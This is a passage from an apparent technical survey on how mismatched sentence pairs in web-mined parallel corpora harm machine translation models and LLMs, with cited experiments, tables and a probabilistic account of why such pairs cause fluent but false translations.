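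To produce more realistic errors, Meng and colleagues gave each source sentence a false target from elsewhere in the clean corpus. They first looked for candidates of similar length that shared more than 40% of their words with the true translation. They then scored each candidate against the source with LASER or a reference-free COMET model, chose the highest-scoring one as the false target, and removed it from the pool to prevent reuse.

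Some of the resulting pairs look just like the replaced content that annotators find in web corpora. The German for "Brussels, 17 March 2015" was paired with the English "Brussels, 4 May 2011", and an invitation to book a room in Edinburgh was paired with one for Amsterdam. Other pairs match less closely, such as a sentence about the European Commission monitoring a regulation paired with one about the Commission preparing for difficulties.

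Two of the paper's authors rated these pairs on the same five-point scale of shared meaning, on which real misaligned pairs scored 3.1 and shuffled ones 1.2. The COMET-selected pairs averaged 2.7 and the LASER-selected ones 2.6. The simulated errors are therefore much closer to real ones than shuffled pairs are, but they share somewhat less meaning with the source than real ones do. Errors in which only a date or a name is wrong may be under-represented.

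### Lost data and false data

Meng and colleagues replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of a clean corpus with false pairs, so their noisy models had fewer correct pairs to learn from as well as false ones. Fortunately, they also trained models on the remaining clean pairs alone, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

$$B_{\text{all}} - B_{\text{mixed}} = (B_{\text{all}} - B_{\text{part}}) + (B_{\text{part}} - B_{\text{mixed}})$$

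Here $B_{\text{all}}$ is the BLEU score with the full clean corpus, $B_{\text{part}}$ is the score with only the remaining clean pairs, and $B_{\text{mixed}}$ is the score with those pairs plus the false ones. The first bracket is the drop in BLEU from losing correct data, and the second is the drop from training on false data.

For German to English, a model trained on the full corpus of 5.8 million pairs scored 33.5, and one trained on half of it scored 32.0. Adding LASER-selected false pairs to that half lowered the score to 30.5, so losing data and adding false pairs each lowered the score by 1.5 points. For English to Sinhala, the full corpus had only 0.9 million pairs. The model trained on all of it scored 22.5, and the one trained on half scored 20.8. Adding COMET-selected false pairs to that half lowered the score to 14.2. Lost data accounted for 1.7 points of the total drop and false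 pairs for 6.6, or about four-fifths.

The same subtraction gives these costs in BLEU points for all the conditions:

| Language pair and share replaced | Lost data | False data, LASER-selected | False data, COMET-selected | Raw web data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German–English, 30% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| German–English, 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
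| English–Sinhala, 10% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| English–Sinhala, 30% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| English–Sinhala, 50% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 |

Differences of two or three tenths of a point are too small to rely on. The larger differences show that false pairs did more harm in the language with less training text, at least when half the pairs were false and the errors were simulated. A shortage of correct pairs can't fully explain this, because COMET-selected errors did more than twice as much damage in Sinhala as LASER-selected ones with the same number of correct pairs. It is unclear why the COMET-selected errors were more harmful.

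BLEU may also understate the harm, since a translation with one wrong name still shares most of its word sequences with the reference. Meng and colleagues scored the same German–English models with a different version of COMET from the one that selected the false targets. With LASER-selected noise at 50%, lost data lowered the COMET score by 1.4 points and false data by 2.5. Even at 10%, where BLEU shows almost no effect, false data lowered the COMET score by 1.7 points.

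The German–English figures don't show that realistic mismatches do more damage per pair than shuffled ones. Khayrallah and Koehn's score fell by 1.9 points when half of the training pairs were shuffled. When Meng and colleagues simulated realistic mismatches at the same share, their score fell by 1.5 or 2.0 points. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and data, and Meng and colleagues did not train a model on shuffled pairs. Realistic mismatches are worse in practice because they are harder to filter out.

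The two studies' results differ much more for raw web data. When half the training pairs came from raw ParaCrawl, Meng and colleagues' German–English model lost 2.4 points, while Khayrallah and Koehn's lost 9.9. Different proportions of untranslated copies might explain the gap, and so might the different models. The 2018 experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and the later ones used Transformers, the design behind most current translation systems. Either way, 9.9 points is a poor guide to what a modern system would lose.

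### Small errors in otherwise correct pairs

While Meng and colleagues replaced whole target sentences, Briakou and Carpuat (2021), in *Beyond Noise*, altered a few words in otherwise correct translations. They started with about 750,000 French–English pairs from WikiMatrix that a classifier had judged equivalent. In one version they replaced a phrase with another of the same grammatical type, in another they deleted a phrase from one side, and in a third they swapped words for more general or more specific ones, such as "animal" for "dog". The table gives average French-to-English BLEU scores over three training runs.

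| Share of pairs altered | Phrase replaced | Phrase deleted | Word substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.89 | 30.89 | 30.89 |
| 20% | 30.82 | 30.62 | 30.49 |
| 50% | 30.40 | 28.95 | 25.04 |
| 100% | 27.01 | 27.50 | 25.18 |

Altering up to 20% of pairs had little effect on the score. Even when every pair had a replaced phrase, the score fell by less than 4 points, because most of each sentence was still a correct translation. Substituting words lowered the score most, although each substitute was close in meaning to the original. The results for word substitution were somewhat erratic, however, with a higher score when 70% of pairs were altered (26.57) than when 50% were.

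Real partial mismatches were also harmful. Briakou and Carpuat kept all of the equivalent pairs and added 0.93 million pairs from WikiMatrix that the classifier had labeled as different in meaning. This more than doubled the training set, to 1.68 million pairs, but BLEU fell from 32.88 to 31.40 for French to English and from 33.53 to 29.53 for English to French. The added pairs caused the whole drop, since no correct data had been removed.

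Those scores are for TED talk transcripts, and the loss depended on the kind of text being translated. On medical text, the English-to-French model lost only 1.6 points instead of 4.0, perhaps because the added pairs contained useful vocabulary that the clean ones lacked. The type of error may also have changed as the set grew, because Briakou and Carpuat got more pairs by lowering the minimum Bicleaner score, which probably let in worse mismatches.

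### Is a bigger corpus better than a cleaner one?

In practice, a developer with some clean data has to decide whether to add a web corpus that mixes correct and false pairs, not a batch of purely false ones. We can use Meng and colleagues' results to answer a version of this question, because a corpus that is 10% false, for example, is the same as a clean half plus an equally large batch that is 20% false. The table rearranges their BLEU scores in this way.

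| Batch added to the clean half | German–English, LASER-selected | German–English, COMET-selected | English–Sinhala, LASER-selected | English–Sinhala, COMET-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0 | 32.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 20% false | 33.0 | 33.1 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| 60% false | 31.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| 100% false | 30.5 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 14.2 |

Adding a batch with 20% false pairs improved the score in every case. Adding one with 60% false pairs left the score unchanged or lowered it, even though the German–English batch contained more than a million correct pairs. The break-even point is therefore between 20% and 60%, and it is lower for Sinhala with COMET-selected errors. In the best audit of released corpora, average misalignment rates were 19% to 42%, mostly below or near the middle of that range, but some languages had much higher rates.

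Experiments with whole corpora had similar results. Van Noord and colleagues trained models from English into ten languages, first on each corpus as released and then on random samples of equal size. They tested the models on FLoRes, a standard set of professionally translated sentences. The table compares CCMatrix, the largest corpus, with the second release of MaCoCu, which had the lowest average misalignment rate. The misalignment figures add up the three alignment faults that annotators marked in each language.

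| Language | Million pairs, CCMatrix / MaCoCu | Misaligned, CCMatrix / MaCoCu | COMET at full size, CCMatrix / MaCoCu | CCMatrix's lead at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 9.5 / 0.5 | 44.5% / 13% | 87.4 / 82.3 | −5.3 |
| Bulgarian | 24.2 / 1.7 | 38% / 26.5% | 90.0 / 86.5 | +0.9 |
| Croatian | 8.3 / 2.1 | 57% / 21.5% | 86.8 / 87.3 | −0.5 |
| Macedonian | 4.3 / 0.4 | 39.5% / 13.5% | 87.3 / 73.0 | −17.5 |
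| Serbian | 13.4 / 1.7 | 40.5% / 20.5% | 86.4 / 85.2 | −1.0 |
| Slovenian | 14.6 / 1.8 | 31.5% / 12.5% | 86.9 / 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Turkish | 31.0 / 1.5 | 23.5% / 41% | 88.6 / 85.2 | 0.0 |

At full size, CCMatrix produced the best model for every language it covers except Croatian, where ParaCrawl came first with 89.0. Croatian also has the highest CCMatrix misalignment rate in this table and the smallest size advantage over MaCoCu. CCMatrix has about four times as many pairs as MaCoCu for Croatian, and eight to twenty times as many for the other languages.

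With samples of equal size, MaCoCu beat CCMatrix in four of the seven languages and tied in two, and it beat CCAligned in six of the seven. The 17.5-point gap in Macedonian probably reflects unstable training more than data quality, because the samples there had only about 360,000 pairs and MaCoCu did worse than CCAligned at that size. Misalignment rates also don't predict the results closely. In Bulgarian, CCMatrix had more misaligned pairs but produced a slightly better model.

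The corpora differ in subject matter as well as cleanliness. FLoRes sentences come from Wikimedia sites, and CCMatrix's developers selected documents that resembled Wikipedia text, which may have helped CCMatrix at both sizes. Comparing the two MaCoCu releases is fairer because they share a crawl. For Turkish, the second release has less than half as many pairs as the first and about half the misalignment rate, and the model trained on it had a higher COMET score (85.2 versus 83.2).

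Removing bad data does not always help, and the gain seems to depend on how much of the corpus is bad. *Impact of Corpora Quality on Neural Machine Translation* (Rikters, 2018) used simple rules to remove duplicates, copies and text in the wrong language. This raised the English-to-Latvian score by 1.60 BLEU, although only 36% of the pairs were left. For English to Finnish, where 83% were left, the score fell by 0.43 BLEU. Many of the removed Latvian pairs were duplicates, though, so the model lost less information than it would have if every removed pair had been unique. The gain also varied for LLMs in *Just Go Parallel* (2025), where filtering the parallel part of an LLM's training data clearly improved English–Chinese translation, slightly improved English–Indonesian, and did not help in the other directions.

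### When more data makes up for errors

The experiments so far compare a few corpus sizes at most. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on samples of up to hundreds of millions of pairs and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(D) = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{D} + C\right)^{p}$$

*L* is the test loss, which is lower when the model gives the reference translation a higher probability. *D* is the number of training pairs in millions, and *C* reflects the model's limited size. The exponent *p* sets how fast the loss falls as data grows, while α raises or lowers the whole curve.

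The team compared about 750 million lightly cleaned ParaCrawl pairs with the roughly 300 million that Bicleaner scored above 0.5. The same exponent, 0.278, fitted both sets. With the published values of α and *C*, the losses at 1 million pairs are 2.52 for unfiltered data and 2.17 for filtered data. At 16 million pairs they are 1.31 and 1.20, and at 256 million both are 1.01. When data is scarce, a developer needs about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs as filtered ones to reach the same loss. Bicleaner kept two in five pairs, so on these figures training on everything would work about as well as filtering but would take more computation.

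This is the best evidence that a large amount of data can compensate for natural noise, but it applies to a language pair with an enormous amount of data. The "unfiltered" set had also already gone through language identification, which would have removed many of the untranslated copies that lowered translation quality so much in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments.

Bansal and colleagues got a very different result when they added artificial noise to the target side, randomising 10% of the characters, deleting 15% of the words and shuffling 10% of the sentence pairs. The fitted curve for this data levels off at a loss of about 1.98, compared with 0.87 for clean data. On those curves, unlimited noisy data would give about the same loss as 1 million clean pairs.

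A higher loss in that comparison doesn't necessarily mean worse translations. A model that has seen many random characters assigns them some probability, which raises its loss on clean text even when its most likely translation is correct. The experiment also combined three kinds of noise, so it can't show the effect of the shuffled pairs alone. It does show that adding data from the same source doesn't necessarily remove the effect of errors in the target text. Similar noise on the source side did much less harm, and the curve levelled off at about 1.00.

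Systematic errors may be harder to overcome with more data than random ones. Bansal and colleagues also trained models on German sentences paired with machine translations into English, so the source side contained the translation model's habitual mistakes. With this data, the exponent itself fell from about 0.27 to 0.20. When data is scarce, ten times as much cuts the loss by about 46% with the higher exponent but only 37% with the lower one. Lookalike mismatches are not the same as machine translation errors, but they also depend on the source sentence, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve for them.

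In a newer scaling study, *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a quality term to a similar formula and test it on 0.5 to 2 million English–German pairs. They blanked out half of the tokens in up to half of the pairs. By their fitted values, a corpus with half its pairs damaged is worth about 62% as much as a clean corpus of the same size. That is more than the 50% that were intact, so the damaged pairs still contributed something. This doesn't show that mismatched pairs help too, because they supply wrong information, whereas blanks only withhold it. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, adding false pairs to the clean half lowered the score in every case.

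More data therefore helps most when well over half of its pairs are correct, its errors are scattered, and there is enough of it. These conditions often hold for major languages but are hardest to meet in low-resource languages, where developers have the strongest reason to accept whatever the web provides. Translators who checked a random sample of NLLB's English–Sinhala pairs found that 54.5% were completely wrong. That is close to the level in Meng and colleagues' experiments, where adding a batch with 60% wrong pairs lowered Sinhala scores.

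## Why do models trained on mismatched pairs produce fluent but false translations?

Translation models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce translations, often fluent, that are largely unrelated to the source. Mismatched training pairs are one cause. For example, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added false pairs to a German–English corpus and trained a model on it. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation that the speaker wanted to avoid in future, the model produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

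### How false pairs teach a model to ignore the source

Even a pair with an unrelated target teaches a model what sentences in the target language look like. Suppose that a share *e* of the pairs in a corpus have unrelated targets, and that nothing in a source sentence reveals whether its target is one of them. The targets *y* that accompany a source *x* then follow a mixture of two distributions:

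$$P(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,P_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) + e\,P_{\text{plain}}(y)$$

$P_{\text{true}}$ is the distribution of real translations of *x*, and $P_{\text{plain}}$ is the distribution of target-language sentences in general. The standard training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a perfect learner would reproduce the mixture of both distributions. Sentences drawn from $P_{\text{plain}}$ are fluent because they are real sentences, but they do not depend on *x*.

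A program that picked translations at random from this mixture would output an unrelated sentence with probability *e*. Most translation systems instead search for the single most probable output, so the result depends on how thinly each term spreads its probability. A long sentence has a huge number of acceptable translations, each with a tiny part of the first term, while the probability of a false target that recurs throughout the corpus isn't divided this way.

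In one of Raunak and colleagues' experiments, the corpus had 160,000 ordinary pairs and 21,000 false ones. The false pairs had only 21 English targets, each repeated 1,000 times with a different German source each time. Each false target appeared in 1,000 of the 181,000 pairs, so a perfect learner would give it a probability of about 0.55% for any input. If each word of a correct 20-word translation has a probability of 0.5 given the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Each false target is then thousands of times more probable. At 0.5 per word, a correct translation would be more probable than a false target only if it had seven words or fewer.

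If the 21,000 false targets had all been different, *e* would be the same, but the outcome would differ because each false target would be far less probable than a correct translation. If an average English word has a probability of 1 in 50 given the words before it, any particular 20-word sentence has a probability of about 10⁻³⁴ under $P_{\text{plain}}$.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how much noise in the training data it takes to make a bad output the most probable one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations and the noise consists of 10 bad outputs, a correct translation remains the most probable as long as less than a third of the data is noise. For a text with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so a perfectly trained model would rank a bad output first even if it had appeared only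 once in a trillion examples.

Real systems don't compare whole sentences in this way. They mostly use beam search, which builds the translation word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step. This often protects the correct translation, because a false sentence has to survive its first words, when its probability is still low. But the mixture also shows why a translation that starts badly tends to stay bad. Given the words produced so far, $y_{<t}$, the weight of the plain-text term is

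$$w_t = \frac{e\,P_{\text{plain}}(y_{<t})}{e\,P_{\text{plain}}(y_{<t}) + (1-e)\,P_{\text{true}}(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

This example uses *e* = 0.116, the share in Raunak and colleagues' experiment, and assumes that the false targets are all different and that each of their words again has a probability of 1 in 50 as plain English. If the first three words are good translations, each with a probability of 0.5, $w_t$ falls below 1 in 100,000, and the rest of the sentence depends on the source. If a translator would choose each of those words only one time in a thousand, $w_t$ rises to 99.9%, and from then on the model is in effect continuing an English text unrelated to the source.

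Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, observed a similar switch in a trained English–French model. They studied untranslated copies rather than mismatches, but copies have the same advantage in search, because each source sentence has only one exact copy. The probability of copying the first source word was low and matched the rate of copies in the training data, but after about three copied words, each further one was almost certain. A wider beam is more likely to keep the copy among its candidates through those first words. In an English–German experiment with a beam of 20 candidates, adding 1% copies to clean training data lowered BLEU by 3.3 points.

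The mixture is an idealisation because the source sentence is often a clue to whether a pair is false. If most false pairs come from one website or one kind of text, *e* is high for inputs that resemble that text and close to zero for others. A model can then translate most inputs well and fail badly on a few.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The same reasoning applies to partial mismatches. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelt. Stories sampled at random from a perfect model of this collection would contain ten misspellings on average, but the most probable story would contain none, because the correct spelling is more likely than an error at every position.

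Ott and colleagues tested this kind of choice by replacing every occurrence of ten words on the target side of the training data. Each word had two substitutes, mixed in varying proportions. Random samples from the trained model reproduced those proportions closely, but beam search used the more common substitute more often than it appeared in the training data. Beam search therefore tends to remove errors that are in the minority and exaggerate those in the majority.

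Suppose a corpus has 1,000 source sentences that mention Basel, and 100 of their target sentences name another city. If the errors are scattered and the wrong city varies, "Basel" is still by far the most common choice, and the model outputs it. But if all 100 come from a hotel site whose template always puts Bern in place of Basel, nearly every training example that resembles the template supports "Bern". The model would then probably translate the city correctly in a news report and wrongly on a hotel page, even though 90% of the pairs name the right city. Such errors are plausible in mined corpora, though nobody has measured how common they are.

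### Which false pairs cause which failures

Raunak and colleagues trained models on the same 160,000 pairs plus 21,000 false pairs, which followed one of four patterns. They then read the models' translations of 21 probe sentences. In two of the patterns, the false pairs repeatedly used the probe sentences as their sources. In the other two, the models had not seen the probe sentences in training. The table shows the results for German to English.

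| False pairs added | Test BLEU | Translations of the 21 probe sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources and 21,000 different targets | 33.75 | 7 hallucinated (33%), with no loops or copied training sentences |
| 21 targets, each with 1,000 different sources | 33.26 | 9 hallucinated (43%): 8 copied training sentences and 1 loop |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 34.03 | 16 got stuck in repetition loops (76%) |
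| 21 false pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | All 21 reproduced the false target exactly |

The mixture predicts that the model will copy repeated targets, and the model did copy them. It hallucinated on only nine of the 21 probe sentences, so it used the source more than the worked example would suggest.

Repetition loops arose when the same source sentence was paired with 1,000 unrelated targets. For such a source, *e* is effectively 1, so the model can learn only the general distribution of English sentences. Searching that distribution for its most probable sentence tends to produce bland, repetitive text, a problem Yoshida and colleagues also note in general language models. One output began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated itself.

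Test BLEU hardly changed under any pattern, and two of the models that failed almost completely on the probe sentences scored higher than the clean model. This is probably because the test set consists of TED talks, like the 160,000 ordinary pairs, while the false pairs used text from a separate corpus, which the probe sentences resembled. BLEU did fall in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, where the shuffled pairs came from the clean corpus. Testing can therefore fail to reveal a serious fault if none of the test sentences resemble the sources of the false pairs.

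The percentages are very rough because there were only 21 probe sentences. Nine hallucinations out of 21 are compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 63%. The effects were also weaker from English to German, where repeated targets caused two hallucinations, all-different pairs caused three, and repeated sources caused ten loops. The corpus was small too, so the experiment is better evidence that each pattern can cause its particular failure than of how often it does so in large systems.

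### When models train on other models' translations

Developers often use one translation model to produce training data for another. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text back into the source language, and each translation becomes the source side of a new pair. In distillation, a large "teacher" model translates the source side of a corpus, and a smaller "student" model trains on those translations. In both methods, a hallucinated translation can become part of a new mismatched pair.

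Raunak and colleagues used their noisy models to translate the original 160,000 German sentences for distillation and 1 million English sentences for back-translation. They estimated the number of hallucinations automatically by taking the 1% of outputs with the lowest LASER similarity to their inputs and counting those that repeated words in a loop or that the model had also produced for other inputs.

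| Model that generated the data | Distillation | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original human translations) | 41 | – |
| Trained without added false pairs | 120 | Not reported |
| All-different false pairs | 119 | 5,009 |
| Repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated pairs | 136 | 12 |

The count rose from 41 to 120 even with a model trained without added noise, so some of the increase comes from distillation itself, or from correct translations that happen to recur. Repeated targets raised the count far more, to 688.

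The back-translation figure for repeated targets is probably too low. The method could count at most 10,000 of the million outputs, and it counted 7,280. Without the similarity limit, 176,184 outputs (17.6%) were sentences the model had produced for more than one input. False pairs made up 11.6% of that model's training data. Raunak and colleagues generated the back-translations by random sampling, so training on this mixture of true and false pairs should produce a share of roughly this size.

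*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025), a larger study, found that distillation spreads some errors and removes others. It used corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs in five translation directions and compared students with baseline models of the same size trained on the original pairs. Looping hallucinations were 31% more frequent in the students on average, although the increase varied widely and there was none in one direction. Students also had a 57% higher rate of a kind of memorisation in which they output a complete training target after seeing at most three-quarters of the source. For example, one student received a Polish phrase about the team representing Trinidad and Tobago, with the words for "in football" cut off, and still output "Trinidad and Tobago national football team".

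On the lowest-quality pairs in the corpus, however, the students' translations scored better than the baselines' and the teachers'. This fits the difference between random and systematic errors. A student trains on the teacher's most probable translations, which leave out many of the random errors in the teacher's training data but keep any error that the teacher has learned as the most probable output. Dankers and Raunak also reduced looping by more than half by briefly retraining the teacher on pairs that it translated confidently and almost exactly. Retraining on random pairs did not reduce looping.

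### What partial mismatches do to confidence

Briakou and Carpuat also measured the confidence of models trained on their altered WikiMatrix pairs, meaning the probability that a model gives to each word it outputs. Every type of alteration lowered confidence, with replaced phrases lowering it most and deleted phrases least. The differences were largest near the start of a sentence, where a model has few earlier words to predict from.

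Real mismatches had the same effect. When Briakou and Carpuat added their largest set of divergent pairs, the model's average confidence when translating from English to French fell from 74.4% to 68.4%. Its accuracy, the share of output words that were correct, fell from 61.8% to 56.9%, so it was still overconfident by more than 11 points.

Lower confidence also makes it harder to separate good continuations from bad ones during the search. Adding the divergent pairs almost doubled the frequency of repetition loops in French-to-English translation. Among the artificial errors, replaced and deleted phrases caused more loops than word substitutions, although substitutions had lowered BLEU the most. Counting loops would therefore miss much of the damage from small changes of meaning.

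### Other causes of hallucination

Models can also hallucinate because they process the source poorly. In the mixture, anything that lowers the probability of the correct translation has the same effect as a larger share of false pairs. A few mismatches might therefore be harmless on familiar text but cause hallucinations on unfamiliar text.

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, trained an English–German model on a standard news-translation dataset and tested it on other kinds of text. They counted an output as hallucinated if it shared almost no words or word pairs with the reference translation. By this measure, the model hallucinated on 6% of legal sentences, 8% of TED talk sentences, 18% of medical sentences, 34% of film subtitles and 43% of IT texts. These rates are probably too high, since a short subtitle can be correct without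 sharing any words with the reference.

Yan and colleagues then tested how well each layer of the model could predict the translated words. On TED talks, the first layer, which represents individual source words, reached 39.0% accuracy overall but only 28.6% on sentences that led to hallucinations. Most of the gap existed before the model combined the words into a sentence. This suggests that the model had learned those words poorly, though it doesn't show why.

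Memorised examples are another cause. Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on different random parts of a corpus and compared how well they reproduced each pair when it was in the training data and when it was not. A large difference means the models had memorised the pair. The team then put one common word in front of each source sentence, which caused hallucinations for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and 1 of 100 others. The gap was smaller with stricter measures of memorisation, at 42 to 2 and 8 to 4.

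The memorised pairs that Raunak and colleagues list are mostly unusual rather than false. One pairs a German eating noise, repeated four times, with the English "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". The list of weakly memorised pairs includes a clear mismatch, in which the German means "and we had no idea where he was" and the English is about a technological problem that seems to be solved. That pair scored only 0.08 for memorisation, compared with 0.94 for the eating noise. This single example fits the prediction that a model learns little from an isolated mismatch.

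Exposure bias, a difference between how a model is trained and how it is used, can also contribute to false translations. During training, the model always continues from the correct earlier words, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reviews possible causes of hallucinations and cites work by Wang and Sennrich in which a training method designed to reduce exposure bias also reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text.

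It is difficult to tell whether a bad translation comes from bad data or bad search. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find a Chinese–English model's most probable output for each sentence, and 57.7% of these outputs were empty. When they fixed the output length, the most probable outputs were almost always fluent and relevant, as long as the length was sufficient. The model could therefore translate, but it often gave an empty output a higher probability than a good translation. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that researchers can blame such an output on the model only after ruling out that the training data implies it.

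Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a hallucinating model still uses the source sentence. They made small changes to English sentences, such as adding misspellings or an extra first word, and collected 2,200 cases in which the change turned the Chinese translation into a hallucination. They estimated how much each source word and each earlier output word contributed to the output. The source as a whole contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations. But in the hallucinations, that contribution came from a few source words and barely shifted between them from one output word to the next, whereas in a normal translation it shifts across the source sentence as the model translates.

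This is still compatible with the mixture, since a few source words may be enough to trigger a memorised sentence, and a source can influence an output without determining its meaning. But it means that $P_{\text{plain}}$, which does not depend on the source, is too simple to describe what happens inside a model.

### Hallucinations in large multilingual models and LLMs

The strongest evidence from large systems comes from M2M-100, a family of translation models for 100 languages whose training data included CCMatrix and CCAligned. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of M2M-100 on professionally translated Wikipedia sentences, in both directions between English and 32 other languages. The table gives the average share of hallucinated translations, with the median across language pairs in brackets.

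| Model | Low-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million parameters | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% (0.05%) | 0.03% (0%) |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% (0%) | 0.01% (0%) |
| 12 billion parameters | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

A few languages with very high rates account for most of the low-resource averages. Low-resource languages tend to have fewer and worse training pairs, so these rates alone can't show which problem is responsible.

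Other results from the same study point more directly to the training data. In some low-resource languages, models of different sizes produced the same toxic sentences for many different inputs. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the crawled training corpora and found targets that matched these outputs exactly. Repeated false targets caused the same pattern in the small experiment. SMaLL100, a student model distilled from the largest M2M-100, also produced some of the same toxic sentences.

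They also tried replacing each hallucinated translation with the output of another model. Models from the same family, which share most of their training data, corrected loops more often than they corrected detached translations. Models from outside the family improved the translations much more. We would expect this if detached translations come largely from the training data, although models in the same family also have similar designs.

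The distilled model SMaLL100, however, hallucinated on 2.4% of low-resource translations, compared with 11.2% for its teacher. Its developers had given every language pair equal weight in training and used a much smaller decoder, the part of the model that generates the output. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the source.

Unfamiliar subject matter also affected these models less. They did not consistently hallucinate more often on medical text about COVID-19 than on Wikipedia text, perhaps because their 7.5 billion crawled training sentences already cover most subjects.

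For Sinhala to English, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, offer an explanation close to the mixture. They suggest that the model has a strong command of English but a weak grasp of the Sinhala source, so it can write a probable English sentence that ignores the source. They didn't test this directly. Across eight translation systems, the rate of suspected hallucinations varied by a factor of about ten. The probability a system assigned to its own translation correlated only weakly to moderately with whether their detector flagged it (rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.44). Command of English can't be the whole explanation, because Guerreiro and colleagues found more hallucinations in translations out of English than into it.

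LLMs tend to fail differently from conventional translation models. Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2023 on slightly altered inputs. When it hallucinated, it often wrote in the wrong language, added extra text, or replied that the sentence could not be translated. None of its hallucinations were loops of repeated characters, which are common in conventional models. Asking for another translation fixed most of the hallucinations, so the model was usually able to translate the sentence.

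LLMs rarely hallucinate when translating languages they have been trained on heavily. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) ran 500,000 English news sentences through ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2. The hallucination rate was 0.01% for German, 0.08% for Icelandic and 0.46% for Chinese. Chinese had the highest rate even though it has far more text than Icelandic, so the amount of data isn't the only factor. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely.

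LLMs can still fail on almost everything in languages with very little text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, the output for a whole set of medical conversations was often hallucinated. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, some stayed on topic but said something else, and some added invented content to a real translation. Many had religious themes, possibly because much of the available text in such languages is religious.

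The prompt also affects how often LLMs hallucinate. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked five LLMs' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language variety. With ordinary prompts, about 15 to 17% of the translations contained hallucinated or inconsistent content. Adding dialect-specific translation guidance to the prompt lowered the range to 12.6 to 13.8% without any change to the models' training.

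## Do large language models learn from mismatched pairs in the same way?

LLMs need correctly matched text to translate well, but pairs of unrelated sentences have so far done them little measurable harm. The same may not be true of partial mismatches, which are the most common kind in most of the released corpora that annotators have checked. Nobody appears to have tested how they affect an LLM during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training.

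In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict each token of a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. A translation model does something similar, but for an LLM a sentence pair is just another piece of text, often with "English:" before one sentence and, say, "Indonesian:" before the other. The LLM can still learn something about each language from a pair that doesn't match. It is usually also trained on far more text that isn't in pairs, so it has other ways to learn what words mean.

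### How LLMs come across bilingual text

Some bilingual text gets into LLM training data by accident. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) studied this in PaLM, an earlier LLM from Google, and found that the model's ability to translate was closely linked to this text, especially to sentences next to their translations. Models trained without bilingual text could not translate between English and languages with non-Latin scripts.

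Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, counted the bilingual documents in 240 billion tokens of web text in English, German, Spanish and French. About 2% of the documents mixed English with one of the other languages. An LLM sorted them into three groups:

| Type of document | Share of bilingual documents | Example |
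|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 14% | A flat advertised in French and English |
| Code-switching | 72% | An English text that quotes a song in another language |
| Unrelated | 14% | An English text about forest fires with a French notice about Flash Player |

Parallel documents and unrelated documents therefore each made up only about 0.3% of the whole collection. The unrelated documents resemble complete mismatches, except that nothing presents their two texts as translations of each other.

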